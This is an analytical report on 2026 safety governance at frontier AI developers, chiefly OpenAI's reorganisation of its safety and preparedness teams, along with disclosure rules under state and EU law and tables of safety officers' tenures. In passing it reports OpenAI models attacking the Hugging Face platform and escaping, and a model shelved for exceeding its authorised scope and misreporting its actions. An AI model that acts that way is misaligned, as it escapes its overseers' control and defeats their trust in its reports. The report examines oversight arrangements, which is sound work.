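The managers above him soon changed. That spring, The Information reported that safety now answered to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. This account is secondhand, but later reports also put safety under Chen.

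### July: safety moves further into research

On 10 July WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams under one leader. Heidecke's work had included the preparedness evaluations. In a memo, Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). According to Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI.

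ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* describes Glaese as vice president of research and head of alignment, with a role that OpenAI had expanded to cover safety. Glaese was therefore responsible for making models behave as intended and also managed the people who tested whether they did.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary from aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, and argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. That seems right. If Jain's staff found a serious flaw two weeks before a launch, Jain would take it to Glaese, and Glaese would take it to Chen. Glaese and Chen are both also responsible for research that a delay might disrupt. The first person above them who does not run research is Altman, and he would have a whole company waiting for the launch.

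Mark Chen wrote in his memo that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals.

The evidence can also reach OpenAI's leadership through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but that group may have lost its leader too. Sandhini Agarwal, who became its chair in early 2025, left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether she was still chair when she left, or who has chaired the group since.

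The reorganisation also made one line of the 2025 Preparedness Framework ambiguous. Under the framework, SAG and "the safety organization leader" oversee its design and implementation. After July, that leader could be Jain, who headed Safety Systems, or Glaese, whose title covered all of safety. One of the framework's two overseers is therefore either a research executive (Glaese), much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has been, or someone who works for one (Jain).

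### August: had OpenAI disbanded the team?

The Next Web summarised the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) and added OpenAI's reply on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

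The Financial Times and OpenAI both described senior staff leading the work, with separate people for separate subjects. Neither said OpenAI had stopped assessing catastrophic risks, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The two accounts differ on whether these staff still form a team. The Financial Times placed them inside existing teams, while OpenAI counted them as the preparedness team under a common manager.

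An organisation chart might not settle this, because three leads who report to the same person could be running sections of one team or three separate groups. It would be more useful to know whether anyone compares the biology and cyber results and has time to question both. In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one, but Jain also ran the rest of Safety Systems, whereas Scandinaro's advertised job was preparedness alone.

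| Period in 2026 | Who led preparedness | Head of Safety Systems | Manager of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to spring | Dylan Scandinaro | Johannes Heidecke | Unconfirmed |
| Spring to July | Dylan Scandinaro, as far as is known | Johannes Heidecke | Probably Mark Chen |
| From the end of July | Leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen |

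Scandinaro's role is the largest gap in OpenAI's account. Dent (2026) later updated *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* with OpenAI's position that it had made only one leadership change. That could mean Scandinaro had stopped running the team, but it could also refer to Heidecke's departure. It is unconfirmed what post Scandinaro has held since July or whether he still works at OpenAI.

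It is also unclear whether OpenAI still uses the title "head of preparedness". Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, listed the head of preparedness among those who could propose changes to the framework. The spokesperson's statement in August did not use the title. If OpenAI has dropped it, the company has now split up the work of a head of preparedness twice in about 16 months, after recombining it in between.

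Brockman defended the change, saying that OpenAI's progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

There is a good practical case for making a research executive responsible for safety as well. After its models attacked the Hugging Face platform in July, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A research executive who is also responsible for safety can assign that computing power directly, whereas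 a separate safety department would have to ask the research managers for it.

The same executive can also decide that 20% is too much. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Estimating capabilities is a large part of preparedness work, so a strong evidence team should catch this kind of error. In his explanation, Pachocki did not say whose estimate was wrong.

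CTech and others stressed the timing because the Financial Times reported that the team was disbanded within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. One person told the newspaper there was "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff about the company's focus. But OpenAI had already merged safety into research by 10 July, eleven days before the disclosure, so the change at the end of the month may only have been the next step in that merger. Even so, it was a bad time to change who was responsible for the evidence. Axios, citing WIRED, described a "messy reorganization" of the alignment teams at the same time.

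### September: GPT-6.1 Astra

The first hard case under the new arrangement was the warning about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up. The company delayed its largest training run, so whoever now held the cyber evidence had got the leaders' attention. OpenAI cleared the model for release on 1 September.

Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model could do more complex tasks with less help from people, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relied on the Wall Street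 Journal.

Jain's reasons were that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested how it reported the actions it had taken. The two faults are worse together, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to correct if it also misreports what it did.

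It is unconfirmed whether Jain made this decision, recommended it or only explained it. The 2025 framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the two evaluations concerned how a model behaves, so the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have come from elsewhere in the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also hold back a model that is within every threshold, though there is no public sign that it acted here.

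The decision is still the best evidence that safety staff could prevail after the reorganisation. Because of it, OpenAI gave up a planned launch in its main products. The failure was also in alignment, which was Glaese's field, so Jain's staff had produced a bad result about work that their own senior manager led. If research always won at OpenAI, the company would have found a reason to release the model with a warning.

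This refusal was probably easier than most, though. OpenAI was already selling a model that behaved better on both tests, so customers only missed an upgrade. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nothing suggests that Jain, Glaese and Mark Chen disagreed about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case does not show what would happen if only Jain wanted to hold back a model.

Jain's standing would matter in such a case. OpenAI called Jain interim head of Safety Systems in July and "our head of safety" in August, but it is unconfirmed whether the appointment is now permanent. An interim head depends on the goodwill of the executives who will fill the permanent post, who are probably the same executives whose schedule a refusal would upset. However, Jain gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra under Jain's own name, whereas OpenAI wrote only "we" when it explained its decisions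 on Astra a month earlier.

### The framework that OpenAI is rewriting

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

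The announcement did not set out new decision roles, and whether OpenAI had published a finished version by December 2026 is unconfirmed. Until it does, the written rules are those of April 2025, which do not reflect Glaese's new post or the division of preparedness by subject.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives the clearest sign of what the rewrite may include. The company published it on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that OpenAI should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases like those that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

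This would move the decision earlier. Under the 2025 framework, a model below the Critical threshold needs its safeguards only at release, after the company has spent the money and set a date. If a run could not continue without an accepted safety case, the people who gather the evidence could hold up a model while it was still fairly cheap to change. The requirement would also cover the stage at which the July attack happened.

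How much independence this added would depend on who had to approve the safety case. The research organisation plans the training runs, and since July it has also included the safety teams. If one of its managers could approve the safety case, the same part of the company would propose the run, write the safety case and approve it. It would be better for SAG to approve it, provided SAG's chair came from outside the research organisation. OpenAI could also show the SSC each safety case before training continued, though part-time directors would struggle to read many of them.

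On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: secure test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse once customers have it. Internal use is a sensible point for a formal decision, because a model can do harm inside a company long before anyone sells it. It is unconfirmed who, if anyone, must approve the move from one stage to the next.

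### October: a resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He is not known to have held a safety decision role, but he criticised the conditions in which others made those decisions. He wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next, it is failing to achieve" the care he thought necessary (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Robinson wanted layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them. Robinson's account fits Mark Chen's July memo, which also described shorter release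 cycles and greater demands on safety staff.

Later that month OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. About a week afterwards they wrote to the SSC, SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, because these groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts, and they asked for clear written rules on both. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them is unconfirmed. The researchers denied leaking information to the press or knowingly overstepping their roles in dealing with outside groups, and said that Wang had opened a sensitive email to an executive by accident and reported it within minutes. Outsiders cannot judge these points from their account alone.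 None of the three is known to have held a decision role, but Wang had co-led the safety cases programme and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. SAG and the SSC depend on people in such jobs to warn them when the official evidence is too reassuring.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations are to work on site in a secure environment, evaluating OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An assessor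 who does not report to Glaese or Mark Chen could tell SAG or the SSC things that a subject lead might hesitate to put in writing. It is unconfirmed whether the assessors can take a finding directly to either body, or whether OpenAI must wait for their findings before releasing a model.

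## What developers must disclose about who decides

California's and New York's AI laws and the European Union's code of practice do not require developers to tell the public who approves their models. Under the two state laws, large developers must describe how they govern safety. The EU code also divides responsibility among several roles and encourages companies to keep one of them separate from research and product work. These rules cover roles and procedures, so a company can usually replace the person in a role without changing anything it has published.

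| Rule | Must the developer define a role? | Name | Notice of change | Conflicts of interest | Who receives the information | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, only describe its internal governance | No | Changes to the framework, within 30 days | No statement required | The public; a state office gets risk summaries | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, only describe its internal governance | Three contacts, who need not be decision-makers | Changes to the framework, within 30 days; a new filing if the contacts change | No statement required | The public gets the framework; a state office gets the contacts | 1 January 2027 |
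| EU code of practice | Yes, four kinds of responsibility | No | Changes to the framework, within five business days | No statement, but a preferred separation of duties | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

### California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, what the law firm ZwillGen calls their "internal governance controls".

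Developers seem to think very little will satisfy this requirement. The governance sections of Google DeepMind's and xAI's 2026 frameworks are two or three sentences long, and neither identifies who approves a release. Whether California has objected to either is not public.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it leaves each company to decide who is responsible for that care. Developers must also send material to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a legislative digest on Plural Policy. Williams and Freund describe quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The state therefore learns more than the public about the risks, but not necessarily more about who decided to accept them.

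New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. Its legislature originally wanted developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's law.

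The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer requires developers to designate senior personnel. They must instead describe their "internal governance practices", much as in California. (This text is from the Assembly's bill. The governor signed the Senate's companion bill, and companion bills normally have the same text.) The old duty would have required each company to choose someone, though not necessarily to make that person's name public.

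New York will require every large developer to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, giving a first, second and third contact. The company must file again every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct a false statement. But the contacts only have to answer the state's questions, so a company could list three lawyers instead of the people who make safety decisions. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact information.

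The statement must also identify large owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50%. Because Anthropic went public in November 2026, it will have to tell New York less about its owners, although securities filings should more than make up for the lost disclosure.

The most useful part of New York's law may be its penalty for large developers that break their own frameworks. From January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a framework requires a safety officer's signature and the company releases a model without it, the state could punish the breach. A breach would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only "appropriate review", so the penalty presumably gives companies a reason to keep their governance sections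 vague.

Enforcement also depends on which document the penalty covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic explains in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from the policy or go beyond it. The best-known promises about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) are in that voluntary policy. It is unconfirmed whether the compliance framework repeats them. If it does not, New York may be unable to enforce them.

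### The EU code

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. They can also comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A company that signs must allocate four responsibilities:

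- oversight of the whole process, for example by a board committee;
- ownership of the risks, which can belong to a head of research or product;
- support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments;
- assurance to the board that the process is adequate, for example from an internal auditor.

The code is the only one of the three rules that covers holding more than one post at once. A large company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it assigns support and monitoring to at least one senior executive who "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or similar work. A company can choose a different arrangement, but it then loses the presumption and may have to explain why that arrangement is good enough.

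By this standard, a chief science officer could own the risks, but somebody else should monitor them. Anthropic could keep an RSO with a research post and still qualify if another executive did the monitoring. It is harder for OpenAI to qualify because its safety teams now report to research executives, and Saachi Jain, who runs the safety work, may not be senior enough. The code requires a member of the company's executive management body. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI has given the monitoring to another executive or relied on a different arrangement.

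The AI Office can probably tell who decides, since companies must give it their full framework, including how they allocate responsibility. They must also send a report on each model that explains how they decided to proceed. The code does not require a name in either document. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

These rules reveal little about a change of personnel. Suppose the company behind Heron replaces its safety officer on 1 March 2027. The framework describes the post without naming the holder, so the company does not have to revise it. It would have to file again with New York only if the old officer was one of the three contacts, and notify the AI Office only if the duties changed too. If the company instead kept the officer and moved the power of approval to its chief of research, that would probably be a material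 change to the framework. The company would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and five business days to send it to the AI Office.

### What a stock market listing adds

Securities law requires more personal detail than any of the AI rules, but about different people. It covers directors, executive officers and large shareholders, because investors need to know who runs the company and what those people stand to gain. A safety officer appears in the filings only if he or she is also in one of these groups or is selling shares in the offering.

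The best example is the S-1 that Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the filing's ownership table to list the founders' jobs and shareholdings.

Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named as RSO in 2024, appears there as chief science officer. He had 242,351,170 shares on 30 September, counting options and stock awards that were available or about to vest. That was about 1.4% of the company, worth about $14.3 billion at the price investors paid that spring. Sam McCandlish, the first RSO and now chief architect, had 231,809,780 shares. Anthropic listed both among the stockholders who planned to sell in the offering, but had not yet filled in how many shares each would sell.

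At the spring price, if an unwelcome safety decision lowered the value of Anthropic's shares by 1%, Kaplan's stake would lose about $143 million. Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Even if Kaplan keeps his pledge, the 20% he retains would lose more than $28 million. This doesn't show that money has influenced any of his decisions.

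The filing contains less about pay. Gerut reports that it gives figures for only two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, because they are the only ones Anthropic counts as executive officers. Each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and has had a salary of $1.4 million since July. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* gives Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025. Kaplan is not in the pay tables, but his pay can be guessed from Anthropic's statement in the filing that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation".

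Leaving Kaplan out of the executive officers has more effect on later disclosures. A listed company generally has four business days to report that a director, the chief executive or one of a few other top officers has left. Executive officers must also report their trades in the company's shares within two business days. Unless Kaplan falls under these rules for another reason, Anthropic could give the RSO's job to someone else without telling investors, and Kaplan could sell shares without reporting each sale.

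It is unconfirmed whether the S-1 or any later amendment, including Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, identifies the RSO. Neither Gerut nor Lichtenberg gives anyone that title, but this is only weak evidence because both were writing about the founders' wealth.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. This is a good test, but to apply it an investor would need to know who has the authority and what that person would lose by using it. The filing details what Kaplan would lose, but an investor may still have to guess whether he is the one with the authority.

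Listed companies must normally follow rules on independent directors as well. But Anthropic expects the founders' special share to make it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which would let it opt out of some of these requirements, including the one for a majority of independent directors. Whether Anthropic has opted out is unconfirmed.

The other developers' experience suggests that shareholders alone won't get these names published. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent have been publicly traded for years, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. None is known to have told investors who approves its AI models. Microsoft does list its executive officers in its filings each year, and its safety framework leaves release decisions to "Executive Officers". That probably narrows the possible decision-makers to a handful of people, though they may delegate the decision.

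### What the seven developers have disclosed

The table below covers what each company has made public, whether or not a law required it. "None known" means no announcement has come to light.

| Developer | Role published | Holder named by the company | Concurrent posts stated | Changes announced | Committee membership public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (framework, April 2025; head of preparedness also in May 2026) | Dylan Scandinaro (February 2026); Saachi Jain, head of safety (August 2026) | Some, for the board committee (September 2024 and September 2026) | Board committee, yes (September 2026); departures of staff, usually after someone else disclosed them (2024 to 2026) | Board committee, yes (September 2024; new member September 2026); advisory group, no (April 2025) |
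| Anthropic | Yes (September 2023; latest version July 2026) | Jared Kaplan (October 2024) | Yes (October 2024) | Yes (October 2024); none known since | No standing safety committee described (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Councils (February 2025); an unnamed "governance function" (since September 2025) | Leaders of two councils (April 2025) | Job titles (April 2025) | None known (December 2026) | Leaders only (April 2025) |
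| Microsoft | Yes, as a group of executives (February 2026) | No (February 2026) | No (February 2026) | None known (December 2026) | No (February 2026) |
| Meta | Yes (April 2026) | Not in the framework (April 2026) | No (April 2026) | None known (December 2026) | No committee described (April 2026) |
| Amazon | Yes, as "senior leadership" (2025) | Not in the framework (2025) | Peter DeSantis's business duties, with no mention of a safety role (December 2025) | New head of model development, with no mention of a safety role (December 2025) | No (2025) |
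| xAI | Risk owners, but no approver (June 2026) | No (June 2026) | No (June 2026) | None known (December 2026) | No committee described (June 2026) |

Some of these entries are old. Anthropic named Kaplan more than two years ago, which does not establish who holds the post in December 2026. Companies keep the membership of board-level bodies more up to date. OpenAI's foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on the day he joined its safety committee, and Anthropic's trust gained a publicly named member, Chris Stubbs, in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

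It is unconfirmed whether the French developer Mistral or leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have named anyone in a comparable role. The AI Act's duties apply to any of them that puts a sufficiently advanced model on the European market, but they could follow the code without publishing a name.

### Whether to name the holders

The usual argument for naming these people is accountability. Publishing a name mainly helps before a model is approved, because someone who expects to answer publicly for an approval has more reason to read the evidence closely and to refuse if it is weak. After a disaster, investigators could find out who approved the model even if the name had not been published. Publishing names also lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Once OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair its safety committee, anyone could look up his job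 at Gray Swan. Nobody outside Meta can run the same check on its Director of Alignment and Risk.

Naming decision-makers also lets outsiders track changes. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela disclosed his own move three weeks late, people could at least recognise it as a change because Sam Altman had named him the year before. Google DeepMind's published documents don't name the members of its Launch Review forum, so they would still be accurate if every member were replaced.

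Companies have two reasonable arguments for withholding names, the first of which is personal security. The people who lead tests for biological or cyber risks know which safeguards failed and how, which makes them attractive targets for spies and criminals. Others might face harassment for blocking a popular model, or for approving one that a campaigner thinks could kill everyone. New York's decision to keep contact details off its public list suggests lawmakers saw some risk in publishing them.

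This argument is much stronger for some people than for others. Alexandr Wang, Peter DeSantis and Jared Kaplan are already prominent executives, so confirming that one of them approves models would add little to the danger. Publicity would do more harm to a biology specialist on an advisory group, and the name of someone who only gives advice is less useful to the public.

The other argument against naming officers is that investors, customers and politicians would put pressure on them, which might make them too cautious or lead them to quit. A chief executive might also use a named subordinate as a scapegoat. But the heaviest pressure on these officers probably comes from colleagues, who already know who they are, and publicity offers some protection against that. Once the press found out about Aleksander Madry's reassignment, Altman had to explain it publicly, which he would not have had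 to do for an anonymous officer.

Some critics think the question of who decides is secondary. In *Who Elected Anthropic*, a Substack essay, vizierprime calls Kaplan the RSO and accepts that he takes the work seriously, but objects, as Williams and Freund do, that Anthropic judges itself. Naming the decision-maker would not fix that, but it takes very little effort and does not get in the way of stronger outside checks.

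The best rule would probably cover only the people who can approve or stop a release and the chairs of the committees that advise them. A company would publish each person's name, other posts and start date, and update the entry within 30 days of a change. It would give the names of other committee members to a regulator in confidence. British financial regulators already keep a public register of who holds senior management posts at banks and since when. New York might not need a new law to try something similar, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

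## Tenure, other posts and reassignments compared

The table below shows the length of each term in months, from its announced start to its announced or reported end, with a range where either date is uncertain. If nobody has reported an end, the count runs to 5 December 2026. That count is marked "at least" if a source from June 2026 or later shows the person in the role, and "up to" if the latest source showing them in the role is older.

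If someone held a job before it carried any safety duty, their tenure starts when the company's framework gave the job a part in decisions. For Johannes Heidecke, the range covers both starting points. The table leaves out chief executives, whose say over releases comes with the job, but includes Sam Altman's committee seat.

| Company | Role | Holder | Start | End | Months | Other posts at the time | Next post |
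|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Sam McCandlish | About September 2023 | October 2024 | 12 to 13 | Chief Technology Officer | Same job; chief architect from October 2025 |
| Anthropic | RSO | Jared Kaplan | October 2024 | None reported | Up to 26 | Chief Science Officer | – |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 9 | MIT professor, on leave; safety committee from May 2024 | AI reasoning research |
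| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | March or April 2025 | 8 to 9 | Possibly chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Health AI, then head of recruiting |
| OpenAI | Shared lead of preparedness | Lilian Weng | July 2024 | November 2024 | 3 to 4 | Head of Safety Systems; safety committee until September | Left; later Thinking Machines Lab |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Nobody named | March or April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 to 11 | – | – |
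| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | End of July 2026 | 5 to 6 | None known | Work on self-improving AI |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Nobody named | End of July 2026 | – | 4 so far | – | – |
| OpenAI | Chair of SAG | Sandhini Agarwal | February 2025 | Probably February to July 2026 | 12 to 17 | Led safety governance work | Left |
| OpenAI | Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | November 2024 | July 2026 | 15 to 20 | None known | Left |
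| OpenAI | Head of Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | July 2026 | None reported | At least 4 | None known | – |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman | May 2024 | September 2024 | Under 4 | Chair of the board (Taylor); chief executive (Altman) | Same jobs |
| OpenAI | SSC, chair since September 2024 | Zico Kolter | August 2024 | None reported | At least 27 | Carnegie Mellon, Gray Swan, Bosch | – |
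| OpenAI | SSC | Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | None reported | At least 30 | Chief executive of Quora | – |
| OpenAI | SSC | Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | None reported | At least 29 | Founding director of Vanderbilt University's national security institute | – |
| OpenAI | SSC | Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | None reported | Up to 30 | Director of Intuitive Machines | – |
| OpenAI | SSC | Paul Christiano | September 2026 | None reported | At least 2 | Adviser at a US government AI testing centre | – |
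| Google DeepMind | Leader, AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | By April 2025 | None reported | Unknown | Chief AGI Scientist | – |
| Google DeepMind | Co-chairs, Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, Helen King | By April 2025 | None reported | Unknown | Chief operating officer (Ibrahim); responsibility executive (King) | – |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Alexandr Wang | April 2026 | None reported | Up to 8 | Runs the unit that builds the models | – |
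| Amazon | Head of model development (inferred) | Rohit Prasad | 2025 | December 2025 | Up to 12 | Same job | Left |
| Amazon | Head of model development (inferred) | Peter DeSantis | December 2025 | None reported | At least 11 | Also runs chips and quantum computing | – |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers | Nobody named | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Risk owners | Nobody named | – | – | – | – | – |

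### The preparedness post

OpenAI announced its first head of preparedness a little over 37 months before 5 December 2026. Madry held the post for almost nine of those months, Candela for eight or nine and Scandinaro for five or six. Together they held it for 22 or 23 months, so the post has had no publicly named holder for the other 14 or 15, about 40% of the period.

OpenAI would probably dispute counting the last four months as vacant, since it says the team still exists and its research leaders report to Jain. If Jain counts as the head from August, the share of time the post was empty falls to just under 30%. Candela's own career profile would also change the count, because it dates his term from March 2024. That would give him about 13 months, several of them overlapping with Madry's.

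Scandinaro's next job is clearer than his previous one. Constantin reported in August that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. This role is narrower and, by most accounts, harder. Self-improvement is also one of the three subjects that OpenAI assigned to research leaders under Jain, so Scandinaro may still be leading one of the three subjects he used to lead, though this is unconfirmed.

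The three completed terms average about seven and a half months, and all were shorter than the one-year term of an ordinary SAG member. Madry and Candela each led the drafting of a version of the Preparedness Framework, but neither led the team for long under his version. It would help if whoever writes the next version stayed long enough to find out which parts don't work.

### Staff, directors and second jobs

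Six people have finished terms in OpenAI's staff roles, and the median term was between eight and nine months. The four directors who made up the SSC after September 2024 have probably all served more than two years, and none is reported to have left.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a median of finished terms includes everyone who left quickly but excludes anyone still in post, such as Kaplan, who may have served as long as the directors. Board seats haven't always been secure either. Taylor, Altman and the committee's staff members all left the committee after less than four months, when OpenAI changed the committee's purpose.

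Still, directors have two advantages. The chief executive can't transfer them to a reasoning project, and a part-time seat doesn't require them to give up other work. Kolter has chaired the committee through Candela's term, the first vacancy, Scandinaro's term and the division by subject. If the committee sees the tests in enough detail, he may now be the person best placed to notice that they have become easier.

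Of the 15 named people in staff roles, six also led research or model development: McCandlish, Kaplan, Legg, Wang, Prasad and DeSantis. Legg is included because of his title, as his part in building Gemini is unclear. The inclusion of Prasad and DeSantis is inferred from an organisation chart. The other nine include Ibrahim, whose operations job has its own commercial pressures, and Agarwal, who may have been planning deployments while chairing SAG.

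All seven of OpenAI's staff holders are among those nine. At the other companies, six of the eight named holders led research or model development. On this measure, OpenAI looks far more independent than the other developers. But the count doesn't include whom holders report to, and Jain has reported to a research executive since July 2026. It also doesn't include what holders do after they leave the role.

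Eight staff terms have ended. Weng, Agarwal, Heidecke and Prasad left their companies. McCandlish stayed in technical leadership. Madry moved to research on reasoning, Candela to health applications and Scandinaro to self-improvement. None of the eight has publicly taken another safety decision role. OpenAI's heads of preparedness didn't run research while they judged it, but two of the three moved to jobs building or applying models. Someone who expects to make that move has a mild reason to stay on good terms with the people whose launches they might delay. The move also gives the teams building models colleagues who know how the tests work.

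### What each reassignment changed

A company can change who holds a role without changing its claims about independence, and vice versa. The next table sorts the known changes by whether the rules changed, only the person changed, or the company divided the duties. It includes Prasad's departure, which is strictly speaking a replacement.

| Date | Change | Kind | Effect on stated independence |
|---|---|---|---|
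| July 2024 | OpenAI: preparedness passes from Madry to Candela and Weng | Only the person | None |
| September 2024 | OpenAI: executives and staff leave the SSC | Rules | Stronger; OpenAI calls the committee independent |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: RSO passes from McCandlish to Kaplan | Rules and person | No claim for the officer, who gains a say over models; the board stops approving tests in advance |
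| February 2025 | OpenAI: Agarwal becomes chair of SAG | Only the person | None |
| March 2025 | OpenAI: Candela's work passes to several teams | Duties divided | None claimed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: approval passes from named councils to an unnamed function | Rules | Weaker, because outsiders can't tell who approves |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: the SSC moves to the Foundation | Rules | Stronger; the chair may not be a director of the company |
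| December 2025 | Amazon: DeSantis replaces Prasad | Only the person | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: Jain replaces Heidecke | Only the person, on paper | None in the framework, but the post now answers to research executives |
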